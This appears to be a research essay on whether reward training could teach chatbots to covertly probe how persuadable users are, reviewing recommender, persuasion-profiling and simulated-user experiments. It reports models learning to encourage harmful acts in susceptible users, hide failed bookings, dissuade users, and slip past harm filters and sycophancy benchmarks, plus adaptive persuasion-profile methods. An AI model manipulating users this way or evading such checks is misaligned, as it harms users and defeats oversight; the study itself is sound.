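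Several recent methods reward a message for what happens later in the same conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the problem of training a sales or support agent when there is no reward until an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved issue. *UserRL* (2025) tests ways of dividing credit among turns, one of which gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, and notes that some turns are exploratory. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue and trains the model towards replies that lead to stronger user engagement, in emotional support and in persuasion for good causes. With rewards like these, probing in the toy model increases the total reward when the susceptibility is common, but usually not when it is rare.

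In theory, a reward for monthly retention gives a chatbot the strongest incentive to probe users, but the signal is hard to learn from. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* reports that the developers of the mental-health chatbot Ash tried choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would come back within days. This hardly worked because a single reply makes so little difference to that prediction. The chosen reply typically scored 0.010 higher than its rivals, compared with 0.140 for a mixture of more immediate signals such as appreciation, insight and disagreement. A model trained on the mixture raised retention after seven days by 2.60 percentage points in a live test with about 6,700 users in each group.

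So in practice, training may replace a long-term goal with a set of short-term ones, which need not reward learning about the user. In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's improvement in predicted retention. It also made the simulated users write about 2.4 fewer words per message, so the chatbot learned less about them. Rewarding message length made the users write more but lowered predicted retention.

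Whether training rewards probing depends as much on the chatbot's memory as on the period over which reward is counted. If a chatbot forgets the user between sessions, it has to ask again each time, and a probe is worthwhile only if it increases reward within the same conversation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) supports the general point in a study of game-playing. Language models trained on reward summed over several attempts at a task, with access to their earlier attempts, explored more and succeeded more often than models trained in the standard way.

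Memory can also make probes unnecessary. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains with a reward model that takes account of a user's long-term history, which may already contain much of what a probe would reveal. But stored information goes out of date. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a test built on simulated months of conversation, all 25 leading models too often chose a preference that the user had since abandoned. If susceptibility to an appeal changes in the same way, the 99 later turns in the table overstate how long a probe's result stays useful.

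### The recommender systems that came first

Researchers worked out much of this for recommender systems before ChatGPT existed. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 used small simulations, with no language models or real users. They are dated, but each isolates a different part of the problem.

Krueger and colleagues built a test with the same structure as a probe that lowers reward now and raises it later. At each step the learner could "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next step. The training objective counted only the current step's points. Ordinary learners defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Q-learning, a standard algorithm,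 kept cooperating in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

In a simulated news service, the outer training loop improved the recommender's accuracy and made readers' interests drift faster and further. One proposed remedy was to rotate learners between environments so that none could benefit later from the changes it had made. This worked in simple tests but not in the news service.

A company that trains models on single replies and then keeps whichever one retains the most users in a split test has added an outer loop of its own. This loop is probably weak, since it chooses among a few finished models rather than repeatedly copying and changing dozens. But because of it, a short reward horizon in training doesn't guarantee that the whole process selects only for short-term effects.

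*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. The simulated users' tastes could change, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The long-term recommender got more engagement than the short-term one, 7.49 against 5.71. Both shifted users' tastes in the same direction, away from their original ones, but the long-term recommender shifted them further. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term recommender. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes reduced the long-term recommender's engagement to 5.28 and raised this score to 6.21.

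Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users. The users also all started with similar tastes, so there was little to learn about any one of them. The result shows that the system influenced users, but probing played hardly any role.

The closest early case of probing comes from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). In its example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely than Bob to open an article on federal politics, so recommending one would help tell them apart.

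In the simulation, a Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to one of five users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The users ranged from strongly left to strongly right, and seeing the opposing side's articles made them like their own side's articles more. The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which Kasirzadeh and Evans interpret as profiling. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It followed the same pattern with the sides swapped for right-wing users, but not for the centrist.

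This strategy probes the user, influences them and then profits, but the probing sacrificed unusually little reward. Averaged over the five users, each source starts with the same click rate of 22%, so the system gave up no expected clicks on its first recommendation, whichever source it chose. The strategy's rewards also weren't much better than those of a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with the best source. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes matters worse, because training settled on the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one with comparable rewards was available.

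Recommender research has since done more work on long-term rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, lists many bandit and reinforcement-learning systems for retention. It describes the same problem that the developers of Ash found, that no single signal captures long-term value, and it also combines several shorter-term signals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) extended the manipulation question to chatbots. The models trained in that study targeted the vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the simulated users.

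### Whether training would find the behaviour

The toy model addresses only whether probing would raise the score, not whether training would produce a chatbot that probes. Krueger and colleagues separate these questions. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* by a learner that behaves that way.

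It suggests why the other two could fail. A model gains reward only if it both asks the question and acts on the answer. A model that asks and ignores the answer loses 0.1 per conversation, and one that would flatter after the right answer but never asks gains nothing. Training that starts from plain replies and makes small adjustments could easily teach the model not to ask before it learns how to use the answers.

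A small penalty for exploring can stop an agent from learning to explore in training, even when the reward for exploring would be many times larger. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports an example from a maze experiment. The agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and every wrong step sent it back to the start, so it needed to remember its mistakes. The five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts. When each wrong step carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point, against a full point for success, every network's success rate fell to zero, although the best possible strategy was still the same. A bonus for visiting new places brought success back, to more than 50% for the two best networks.

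*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the same thing in a chat experiment. The researchers trained a teacher model on conversations with simulated students who had one of two learning styles. Ordinary training on whole conversations didn't teach the model to ask about the style. When they added a bonus for every improvement in a classifier's guess at the style, the model learned to ask in its first turn. Wan and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to rewards that come only at the end and to a tendency to favor whatever suits the majority. But they also cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which strategy is best, which would mean that asking was already worthwhile without the bonus.

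I don't think the experiment can show that, though.

The model that gave the main reward in this task ignored the student's style, so learning the style didn't raise that reward and the chatbot had no reason to ask about it. The theorem also doesn't apply neatly to conversations that end. In those, the bonuses add up to the classifier's final accuracy minus its starting accuracy, so they reward the chatbot for finding out the style whether or not the main reward does. The experiment does show that a developer can easily produce probing on purpose by adding a reward for knowing the user.

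Other results suggest that training can produce exploration without any such bonus. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama language model on three-armed bandit problems, rewarding it only for its winnings. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. The exploration disappeared when each problem lasted only one round on average, or when the model could see only the last few moves.

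Removing all credit for later rounds made no appreciable difference in the bandit problems, which seems to contradict the toy model. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to something like Thompson sampling, in which an uncertain model chooses more randomly and so explores even when exploration isn't rewarded. But, as in the phone shop example, that randomness never leads the model to ask a question that brings no reward itself. In mazes, where exploring takes several steps, removing the credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

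Differences in training data probably explain much of the contrast with the failed maze agents. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of random actions, which included the results of every option. Malegaonkar and colleagues let each agent learn from its own behavior, so once an agent stopped exploring, it produced no more examples of exploration to learn from. A chatbot in reinforcement learning also learns from its own replies, but it already asks questions because it learned from human writing, so training only has to favor the useful ones.

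The most direct evidence from chat comes from Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*. They argue that short-horizon training undervalues replies that explore the user's interests, and try to correct this. Their simulated user, trained on conversations between players and characters in an online game, predicts after each reply how likely the player is to leave. The chatbot's reward for a reply gives 30% weight to the chance that the player stays immediately after it and 70% to the average of that chance at the end of several simulated continuations. The method looks about five exchanges ahead at the start of a conversation and hardly at all near the end, which is also when probing stops being worthwhile in the toy model.

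When training gave credit for later turns, conversations with the simulated user averaged 5.23 exchanges, compared with 4.11 under a standard method that ignores later turns. Other changes to the training produced part of that gain, but adding the credit for later turns as the last step raised the average from 4.53 to 5.23. The difference was smaller with human testers, at 4.95 exchanges compared with 4.60.

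In one published example, a player says they wish the world would blow up. The standard model jokes about watching the fireworks, with a predicted risk of 0.14 that the player will leave. The long-horizon model asks whether something awful has happened, with a predicted risk of 0.22. That risk climbs to 0.63, then falls to 0.17 as the conversation settles on ways to slack off at work, while the joking model loses the player. The question was riskier than the joke at first but apparently helped keep the player later, much as in the toy model. However, this is a single chosen example, and sympathy might have kept the player talking whatever they answered. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether different answers would have changed the model's later replies, so longer conversations alone can't show that it was using its questions to learn about the player.

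## Measuring persuadability: trait studies and persuasion profiles

A chatbot can learn how persuadable a user is only if the user's persuadability stays roughly the same from one attempt to the next. The phone customer might follow the majority on data plans but ignore it when choosing a school for her children. Her reply about the plan would then reveal little about how she responds to persuasion on other subjects, and a probe would waste a turn. Psychologists have looked for a stable trait of persuadability since the 1950s. More recently, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology and the electronics company Philips built systems that try different appeals on a person, record which ones work and choose the next appeal accordingly.

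### Is there a persuadable type?

In the 1950s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Peter Field gave high-school students persuasive messages on varied topics and measured how far each student's opinions moved. Students who were persuaded on one topic tended to be persuaded on others, which suggested that some people are easier to persuade in general.

A chatbot would have to run something close to this test in disguise. It would find out what the user thinks, argue against it, see whether they move, and then do the same on another subject. How much each round would be worth depends on how consistently people respond from one topic to the next. If all the messages measure the trait equally well, and the scores on any two of them correlate at $r$, then a test of $n$ messages has a reliability of

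$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Suppose a test of ten messages had a reliability of 0.80. Then $r$ would be about 0.29, so the general trait would account for about 29% of the variation in how far people move on any one message, and the topic, the wording and chance would account for the rest. Three messages would reach a reliability of 0.55, and seven would reach 0.74. By the shortcut formula for adaptive tests, each message would give about as much information as a well-matched yes-or-no question with a discrimination of 1.3, far more than the 0.5 assumed earlier for an ordinary chat reply. But each message is a whole argument, with the person's opinion measured before and after, and seven of those on unrelated topics would seem out of place in a conversation about phone plans.

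High reliability within one test doesn't prove that the trait lasts for months, or that it is persuadability. A student who wanted to please the researchers would have shifted their opinion on every topic, but might be quite stubborn with a salesman.

Researchers have also studied which kinds of people are easier to influence. In 1992, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood published a meta-analysis of experiments on intelligence, self-esteem and influenceability. People of lower intelligence changed their opinions more than people of higher intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem changed theirs more than people with low or high self-esteem. One explanation is that people have to take in a message before it can persuade them. People with low self-esteem may yield easily but take in less of the message, while those with high self-esteem may take it in but resist it. A chatbot that detected low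 self-esteem and concluded that the user was easy to persuade could therefore be wrong.

In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) measured the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and the Dark Triad (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) in 1,199 Americans recruited online. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 10 on whether to slow the economy to counter climate change, read an argument against their own side, rated how reasonable it was, and gave their opinion again. They then did the same for free trade.

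On each issue, about 43% of participants moved towards the argument, just under half didn't move, and 8% to 9% moved away from it. Those who moved towards it shifted by an average of 2.6 points on climate and 2.2 on trade, and between a quarter and a third of them changed sides. Some of this movement was probably noise. People who start near the end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when asked again, and here that drift would count as persuasion. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading an argument.

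The researchers predicted how each of eight traits would affect persuasion, but only one prediction held up, that more conscientious people would be harder to persuade. Four traits had the opposite of the predicted effect on at least one measure. Narcissists changed their views more. Among people whose views moved at all, extraverts and those high in psychopathy were more likely to change sides, and agreeable people were less likely to. Openness, emotional stability and Machiavellianism made no clear difference. Given so many reversals, it would be unwise to build a targeting strategy on these results before someone replicates them.

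The effects were also small. The paper plots its coefficients on an axis from −0.3 to 0.3. For the amount of persuasion, a coefficient of 0.3 would mean that a person one standard deviation higher on the trait moved about 35% further. Since the average movement was a little over one point, that is about 0.4 of a point on a ten-point scale. The personality test had only two questions per Big Five trait, and a longer test might have found stronger effects.

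Conscientious people found the opposing arguments more reasonable than others did, and extraverts found them less reasonable, even though extraverts were more likely to change sides. (The persuasion figures compare people who gave the argument the same rating, which probably makes conscientious people look more resistant than they were overall.) A chatbot that treats a user's reply as evidence of persuasion could be misled, because someone who says "That's a fair point" may have no intention of changing their mind.

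### Which appeal works on which person

There is some evidence that some people are easier to persuade in general than others, but common personality traits only weakly predict who they are. A persuader may not need to know this, though. A chatbot choosing between "most people take the unlimited plan" and "our engineers recommend the unlimited plan" has to know which line works better on this customer, and she could be hard to persuade in general yet still care a great deal what engineers think.

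Research on differences in persuadability mostly uses the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of six principles of influence. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), want what is running out (scarcity), listen to experts (authority), stick to what they have said (commitment), do what others do (consensus, or social proof) and say yes to people they like (liking). Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, which appeals to a shared identity.

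The same persuasive appeal can work on one person and backfire on another. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) exposed people to appeals repeatedly to estimate each appeal's effect on each participant. For many participants, the estimated effect of an appeal was negative even though its average effect was positive. These differences persisted over three sessions a week apart, so passing moods can't explain them. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) later wrote in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* that this work showed appeals to authority can backfire on up to 35% of people. If individual effects follow a bell curve, a figure of 35% implies that their standard deviation is about 2.6 times the average effect. Choosing the right appeal for each person could therefore matter more than choosing the one that works best on average.

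Kaptein and Eckles also found that personality measures, such as how much a person enjoys thinking hard, explained only a small part of the variation. This gives a chatbot a reason to probe, since it would learn more by trying an appeal and seeing what happens than by passively inferring the user's personality from their writing.

Researchers can also ask people directly, using questionnaires such as the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, which has several statements for each of Cialdini's original six principles. *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* gave the scale's 32 statements, along with ten new ones about unity, to 302 online workers, who rated how far they agreed with each. Four statements, including "It is important to me to fit in", were enough to measure susceptibility to social proof with a reliability of about 0.80. The statements on authority and liking did not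 form stable scales of their own. A chatbot could hardly put such statements to a phone customer without raising suspicion, and disguised versions would probably measure susceptibility less well.

Agreeing with a statement about oneself is also different from acting on an appeal. But in *Can You Be Persuaded?*, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2009) found that measured susceptibility was related to whether people complied with a request that came with a persuasive cue. A harder test is whether using people's questionnaire answers to choose messages changes what they do over days or weeks.

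*Adaptive persuasive systems*, the paper that introduced the scale, tried this with text messages meant to reduce snacking. Participants filled in the questionnaire and kept an online food diary for two weeks. In the second week they received a daily text using the appeal that suited them best, the one that suited them worst, or one chosen at random. From the original analysis of 73 participants, the paper concluded that well-matched messages worked better than random ones and that badly matched messages might have no effect or even backfire.

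Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed the same data more strictly, keeping only the 55 people who had made at least two diary entries in each week. Matched and random messages both still beat mismatched ones, but matched messages no longer did significantly better than random ones. With around 20 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that much of the value of knowing a person's susceptibilities lies in avoiding the one appeal that puts them off. The trial used four appeals, so a random choice would avoid that one three times in four.

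The researchers left out reciprocity and liking because a text message can't do anyone a favour and has no relationship with the reader to draw on. Chatbots help people, and many users like them, so a chatbot would have more appeals to choose from than these systems did.

### How a persuasion profile works

A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of how likely each appeal is to work on a particular person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from questionnaires, from implicit ones, based on behaviour. Implicit profiling is the closest forerunner of the experiment a chatbot might run, because the system learns from its own attempts to persuade.

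Kaptein and van Halteren name three requirements for such a system. It has to recognise the same person each time, though it needn't know who they are. It has to be able to make one request in several ways, such as by citing an expert or other users. And it has to observe whether each attempt worked. Their example is a pair of doors in an office building, one revolving and one sliding, with a screen that urges visitors to save heat by using the revolving door. A camera could recognise a returning visitor and detect which door they took, and the system could then choose the next message based on that visitor's record.

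A new visitor has no record, so the system starts from what it knows about everyone else and gives that less weight as observations accumulate. If an appeal has worked $k$ times in $n$ attempts on this person, the estimate of its success rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + M\mu}{n + M}$$

where $\mu$ is the starting guess and $M$ is the number of observations that the guess is worth. Suppose an appeal to authority works on 70% of people but has worked on this visitor only 30% of the time. The best estimate for the visitor is somewhere in between, and it moves towards 30% as attempts accumulate. The system then picks the next appeal by Thompson sampling.

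### The email trial

Kaptein and van Halteren tested this with a commercial fitness service. Its customers wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who hadn't uploaded for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. The researchers wrote six short paragraphs to insert in the standard reminder, two each for authority, consensus and scarcity. One of the authority paragraphs began, "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data." A reminder counted as a success if the customer uploaded within 24 hours of opening it.

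Between January and July 2011, the system assigned new customers at random to four groups. One got the standard email every time. Another always got an authority message, because 80 people in a pretest had rated that type the most motivating. A third got a random mix of appeals, including the plain email. In the fourth, the system built a persuasion profile of each customer and used it to choose the appeal. The analysis covered the 1,129 customers who received at least three reminders.

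| Group | Reminders per person | Reminders that worked | Customers who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard email | 9.1 | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority only | 9.0 | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 8.9 | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 9.4 | 26.3% | 18.9% |

On the raw figures, the plain email did best. The adaptive system beat the random mix by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a gain of several points. The appeal to authority did worst, although it had ranked first in the pretest, which is a reason to distrust people's opinions about what would motivate them.

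The researchers base their case for the adaptive system on how the success rate changed over time. Reminders became less effective as customers received more of them, and the decline was slowest in the adaptive group. In their model, ten more reminders cut the odds of success by about a third more with the standard email than with the adaptive system. The adaptive group's decline differed statistically significantly from those of the standard and authority groups, but not from that of the random-mix group (p = 0.13). The model also uses the same starting success rate for all four groups, although two of them received different emails from the first reminder on.

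Dropout followed a similar pattern. The adaptive group's dropout rate was 6.2 percentage points lower than the standard group's but only 1.9 points lower than the random group's, and the differences among the four groups were not significant overall. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from varying the emails rather than from profiling, since people presumably tire of reading the same email nine times.

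The adaptive system also had very little data to learn from. Nine reminders spread over four kinds of message allow only about two tries of each. At a success rate of 26%, even the best message for a customer will fail twice in a row 55% of the time.

The starting guesses made this harder. The system began with an expected success rate of 52% for authority and between 39% and 50% for the other messages, roughly twice the true rates or a little less. It also gave each guess only as much weight as about one and a half observations. A single failure therefore cut the estimate for authority from 52% to 31%, below that of the plain email, while a single success raised it to 71%. Because most messages failed, the system would have spent many of its early turns switching between appeals, much as the random mix did. Better starting guesses would have helped, and a chatbot trained on millions of conversations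 might have them. But it would still have too little evidence about the individual, unless it could learn much more from the replies than whether someone had uploaded their data.

### Shops, disclosure and choice

Online shops suit the method better, because they have many customers and can count clicks and purchases. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) found that a shop system using persuasion profiles brought in more revenue than a non-adaptive version. In *Automated adaptive selling*, Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018) ran three field studies in which a retailer's website adapted its sales tactics to each visitor, as a salesperson does face to face. Adaptive selling raised click-through rates significantly. They suggest that the method will become more valuable as online selling moves into channels such as instant messaging.

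These results are more encouraging for profiling than the email trial's, but that trial also looked like a clear success when profiling was compared with a fixed message. To show that the profile caused the gain, a shop would have to compare profiling with a system that varies its appeals just as much without learning anything about the customer.

Researchers can now use existing software to run such comparisons. StreamingBandit, a Python web application for field experiments, chooses what each person sees in real time, using a bandit algorithm the researcher supplies. It treats the task as a contextual bandit problem. In a persuasion experiment, the options would be appeals and the reward would be clicks or sales.

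*Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos, 2011) reports two studies on disclosure, user choice and combinations of appeals. Telling people that a message was meant to persuade them could reduce compliance. A system rewarded for compliance would therefore tend to earn more reward by not disclosing this intent, so training could favor concealment even if no one asked for it.

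The same paper found that letting users help choose the appeal could increase compliance. A chatbot might therefore persuade the phone customer more effectively by asking whether she would rather hear what other people chose or see the costs worked out. She would know the purpose of the question, and the chatbot would get its answer in one turn instead of inferring it from several ambiguous replies. So rewarding a chatbot for persuasion doesn't always favor covert methods, though it doesn't guarantee open ones either.

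The third finding was that a single well-chosen appeal worked better than several at once. One of the probes described earlier was a reply that mentions price, popularity and convenience together to see which the user picks up. Given this finding, such a reply would probably persuade less well at the time than a single appeal, though it could teach the chatbot more.

### What the designers had to supply

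The email system comes close to meeting all four conditions for a covert adaptive experiment. It estimated how each customer responded to different appeals and kept the estimates for months. It sometimes sent a message because that message's effect was still uncertain, and it used the outcome to choose later ones. Kaptein and van Halteren don't describe telling customers about this, and a customer couldn't tell from a reminder mentioning experienced coaches that an earlier message about scarcity had failed. The purpose was benign, and the server that chose the messages stored only a scrambled identifier for each customer, but neither fact would have revealed the experiment to them.

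Machines have been able to profile how people respond to persuasion, and act on those profiles, since at least 2011. This doesn't require a language model, because the arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. More recent work has applied the idea to conversation. In *Adaptive Data-Driven Persuasive Communication for a Conversational Agent to Support Behavior Change*, Albers, Brinkman and Neerincx base their approach on human therapists, who continuously adapt how they persuade a client.

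In the systems that Kaptein and his co-workers built, however, people made every important choice. They listed the appeals, wrote a message for each one, defined success, and picked the bandit algorithm. They also gave each user an identifier so that the record would survive from one message to the next. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is given none of this. It would have to learn from reward alone to treat "most people choose this" and "experts recommend this" as different appeals, to recognise from a user's reply whether one of them had worked, and to retain that knowledge for a later request.

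Language models probably learn some of the first two from their training text, which has many examples of salesmen and negotiators at work and of people describing how someone persuaded them. The third is less certain. In the email system, the code updated the profile after every message, whether or not this improved the results. A chatbot would learn to do this only if training rewarded it, and in the email trial, keeping a profile had no clear advantage over varying the message without one.

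## Experiments that train models on simulated users

In Kaptein and van Halteren's email system, code formed and used an estimate of each user. Two experiments come close to testing whether training could teach a chatbot to do the same. Williams and Carroll trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement, and the models learned to tailor their behavior to users in harmful ways. Wan and colleagues trained models to teach or advise simulated users, with a bonus for finding out what kind of person each one was. Those models learned to probe users, but neither experiment clearly produced both probing and harmful tailoring.

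### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and Carroll started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users. A second language model, which knew what each user wanted to hear, took the user's place and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers read off the probability $p(k)$ that this rater gave to each score $k$ and used the average as the reward:

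$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. This method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits real products because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. In conversations with more than one exchange, every reply got the same label, based on the conversation's average rating. An early question could therefore get credit for a later success, which is necessary for training to reinforce probing.

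There were four settings. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit.

| Setting | Exchanges per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | 1 | To encourage drinking, gambling, theft or violence |
| Ticket booking, where the booking tool always fails | 2 | To hide the failure, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
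| Political questions | 1 | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the rewarded replies often contradicted the model's safety training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The risky-advice setting comes closest to ordinary persuasion. The simulated user was undecided, and a language model judged from the conversation how likely they were to go ahead. Users who went ahead had a good time and rated the chatbot highly, which Williams and Carroll admit is unrealistic. But this setting didn't reward the chatbot for telling users apart, so it learned a more persuasive pitch to use on everyone.

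The booking setting shows that a trained model may ask questions for reasons other than learning about the user. The model learned to carry on as if the booking attempt had never happened and ask the user for more details. It also learned to ask whether the user was sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. Training on approval taught the model to use these questions to stall or dissuade users, which could work even if the answers gave it no useful information.

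### Harming only the users who reward it

For the best-known result, Williams and Carroll divided the therapy users into susceptible users and others. Each conversation opened with notes on the user's name, job, problem, history and character traits, formatted like a chatbot app's saved memory, followed by a message from the user. The susceptible users' traits suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' traits suggested that they were independent. The rater's instructions also differed between the groups. In the overspending scenario, a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while the other users wanted the chatbot to tell them not to.

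Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and to give everyone else proper advice. The rate of harm among susceptible users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a post about the work, Williams and Carroll argue that the number of examples probably matters more than the proportion, since a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If so, a popular product could supply enough examples of even a very rare type of user.

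The model passively inferred what the user was like and tailored its reply accordingly. It could not have been probing, because it had all its information about the user before it began writing, and the conversation ended after its reply, so it had no chance to use an answer. Williams and Carroll explain that the memory notes partly stood in for what a chatbot might gather during a very long conversation. The experiment therefore tested only how the model used information it had been given.

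The model learned to recognise who would reward encouragement, which is not quite the same as recognising who is persuadable. The susceptible users already leaned towards the harmful behaviour and rewarded the chatbot for endorsing it. Replying to a critic online, Carroll (posting as micahcarroll) conceded that these users were not truly gullible, because they would never give a thumbs-up to a reply that made them face hard truths. Recognising such users helps a chatbot flatter them, but it is little evidence of whether they would change their minds about phone plans.

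### When the opening gives less away

The critic objected that the notes directly identified which users were easy to manipulate. Carroll agreed that this was a poor design choice but doubted that it had helped the model, because a safety-trained chatbot is more careful at first with a user described as gullible. Later experiments supported him, and Williams and Carroll report four variants of the therapy setting in which half the users were susceptible and the opening of each conversation gave either other clues about which ones they were or no clues.

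In one variant, the notes mentioned only a favourite colour. Susceptible users had red armbands and red football boots, and the others collected blue things. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. Evidently, any detail that correlated with the reward was enough, and the model didn't need to understand why a person might be vulnerable.

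Two variants dropped the notes, so the only clues were in the user's first message. When those clues were fairly clear, the model again learned faster than with the notes. When they were faint, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations of one exchange but had no trouble in conversations of two, presumably because the user's second message provided the missing information.

In the last variant, susceptible and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said after its first reply. After training, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. If a harmful first reply was enough to make a conversation count as harmful, then at most about 20% of first replies in either group were harmful, since the chatbot couldn't yet tell the groups apart. Most of the harm to susceptible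 users would therefore have come after they answered.

In Williams and Carroll's work, this is the closest that approval training comes to a covert adaptive experiment. The model used a reply to decide whom to harm. It is unknown whether it chose its first message to draw out that reply. Such a probe could have been worthwhile. In the toy model of flattery, with half the users susceptible, a perfect probe loses 0.1 and gains 0.15 on a single later turn. But a probe may not have been necessary, because simulated therapy users in longer conversations were instructed to press the chatbot for decisive answers and to seek validation. Such a user could easily reveal their type in response to any first message.

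To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check whether the model's first messages drew more revealing answers after training than before. Williams and Carroll don't report this comparison.

The identical-openings result also can't be combined with the 2% result. If the model kept its rates of 75% and 20% in a population where only 2% were susceptible, just 7% of the users it harmed would be susceptible, and the rest would rate it poorly. Williams and Carroll expect the rates to change with the mix of users, so training would probably make the model more cautious or push it to get better evidence of susceptibility before acting. The experiments don't settle whether a model would learn to seek that evidence, which would be probing.

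The researchers also tried longer conversations, of up to ten turns, which would give a chatbot more time to use what it learned from a probe. Training became so unstable that harm did not rise much above the level seen with one or two turns. They blame the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot with modern long-horizon training would learn.

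### Filters, benchmarks and written reasoning

Williams and Carroll tried to prevent the harm while still training on user feedback. They first mixed in standard safety examples, which train a model to prefer harmless replies. This helped little, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then screened the conversations to remove harmful ones before training. This filter had four versions: a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best, and they failed in two ways.

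In the therapy setting, the filter could recognise harmful replies well. By the end of training, one version was rejecting nearly every conversation, yet the model kept producing harmful replies. Williams and Carroll's explanation is that among the replies that passed, the slightly more encouraging ones still got better ratings than the slightly less encouraging ones. The model learned from these mild examples to be more encouraging, and became much more so than the examples themselves.

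In the booking setting, the filter missed the problem even though it had access to the failed bookings and was instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. The model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, and instead steered them away from booking. A question chosen to test a user would be at least as hard to filter out, because the question by itself may be harmless or even considerate.

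Ordinary safety tests did no better. Two measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question or its opinion of a poem when the user expresses a view. A third measured how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. The therapy model trained on simulated users, 2% of them susceptible, scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples during training improved a therapy model's scores but left it about as harmful as before.

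Carroll later corrected the paper's claim that one of the sycophancy scores rose only slightly even for the most harmful models. The score rose more for the model trained on political questions. He also thought that the therapy models would look much worse if the test questions included the character traits of a susceptible user. That seems likely, given how the models had learned to respond, but the tester would have to guess the right cue, and few would guess a detail such as red football boots.

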